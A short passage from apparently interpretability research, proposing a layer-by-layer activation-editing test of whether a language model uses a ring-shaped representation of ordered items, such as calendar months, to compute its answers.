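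The most direct test would be to move the last token's activation one place round the ring that follows the stated order, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the answer also moves one place in that order. Researchers would have to repeat the edit at different layers, because Gupta and colleagues found that the effect of moving along the calendar ring depends heavily on the layer. If the edit changed the answer only in the last few layers, that would suggest that the ring holds an answer the model has already found. An effect in layers before the answer forms would be the first good evidence that the model uses the new ring to find it.
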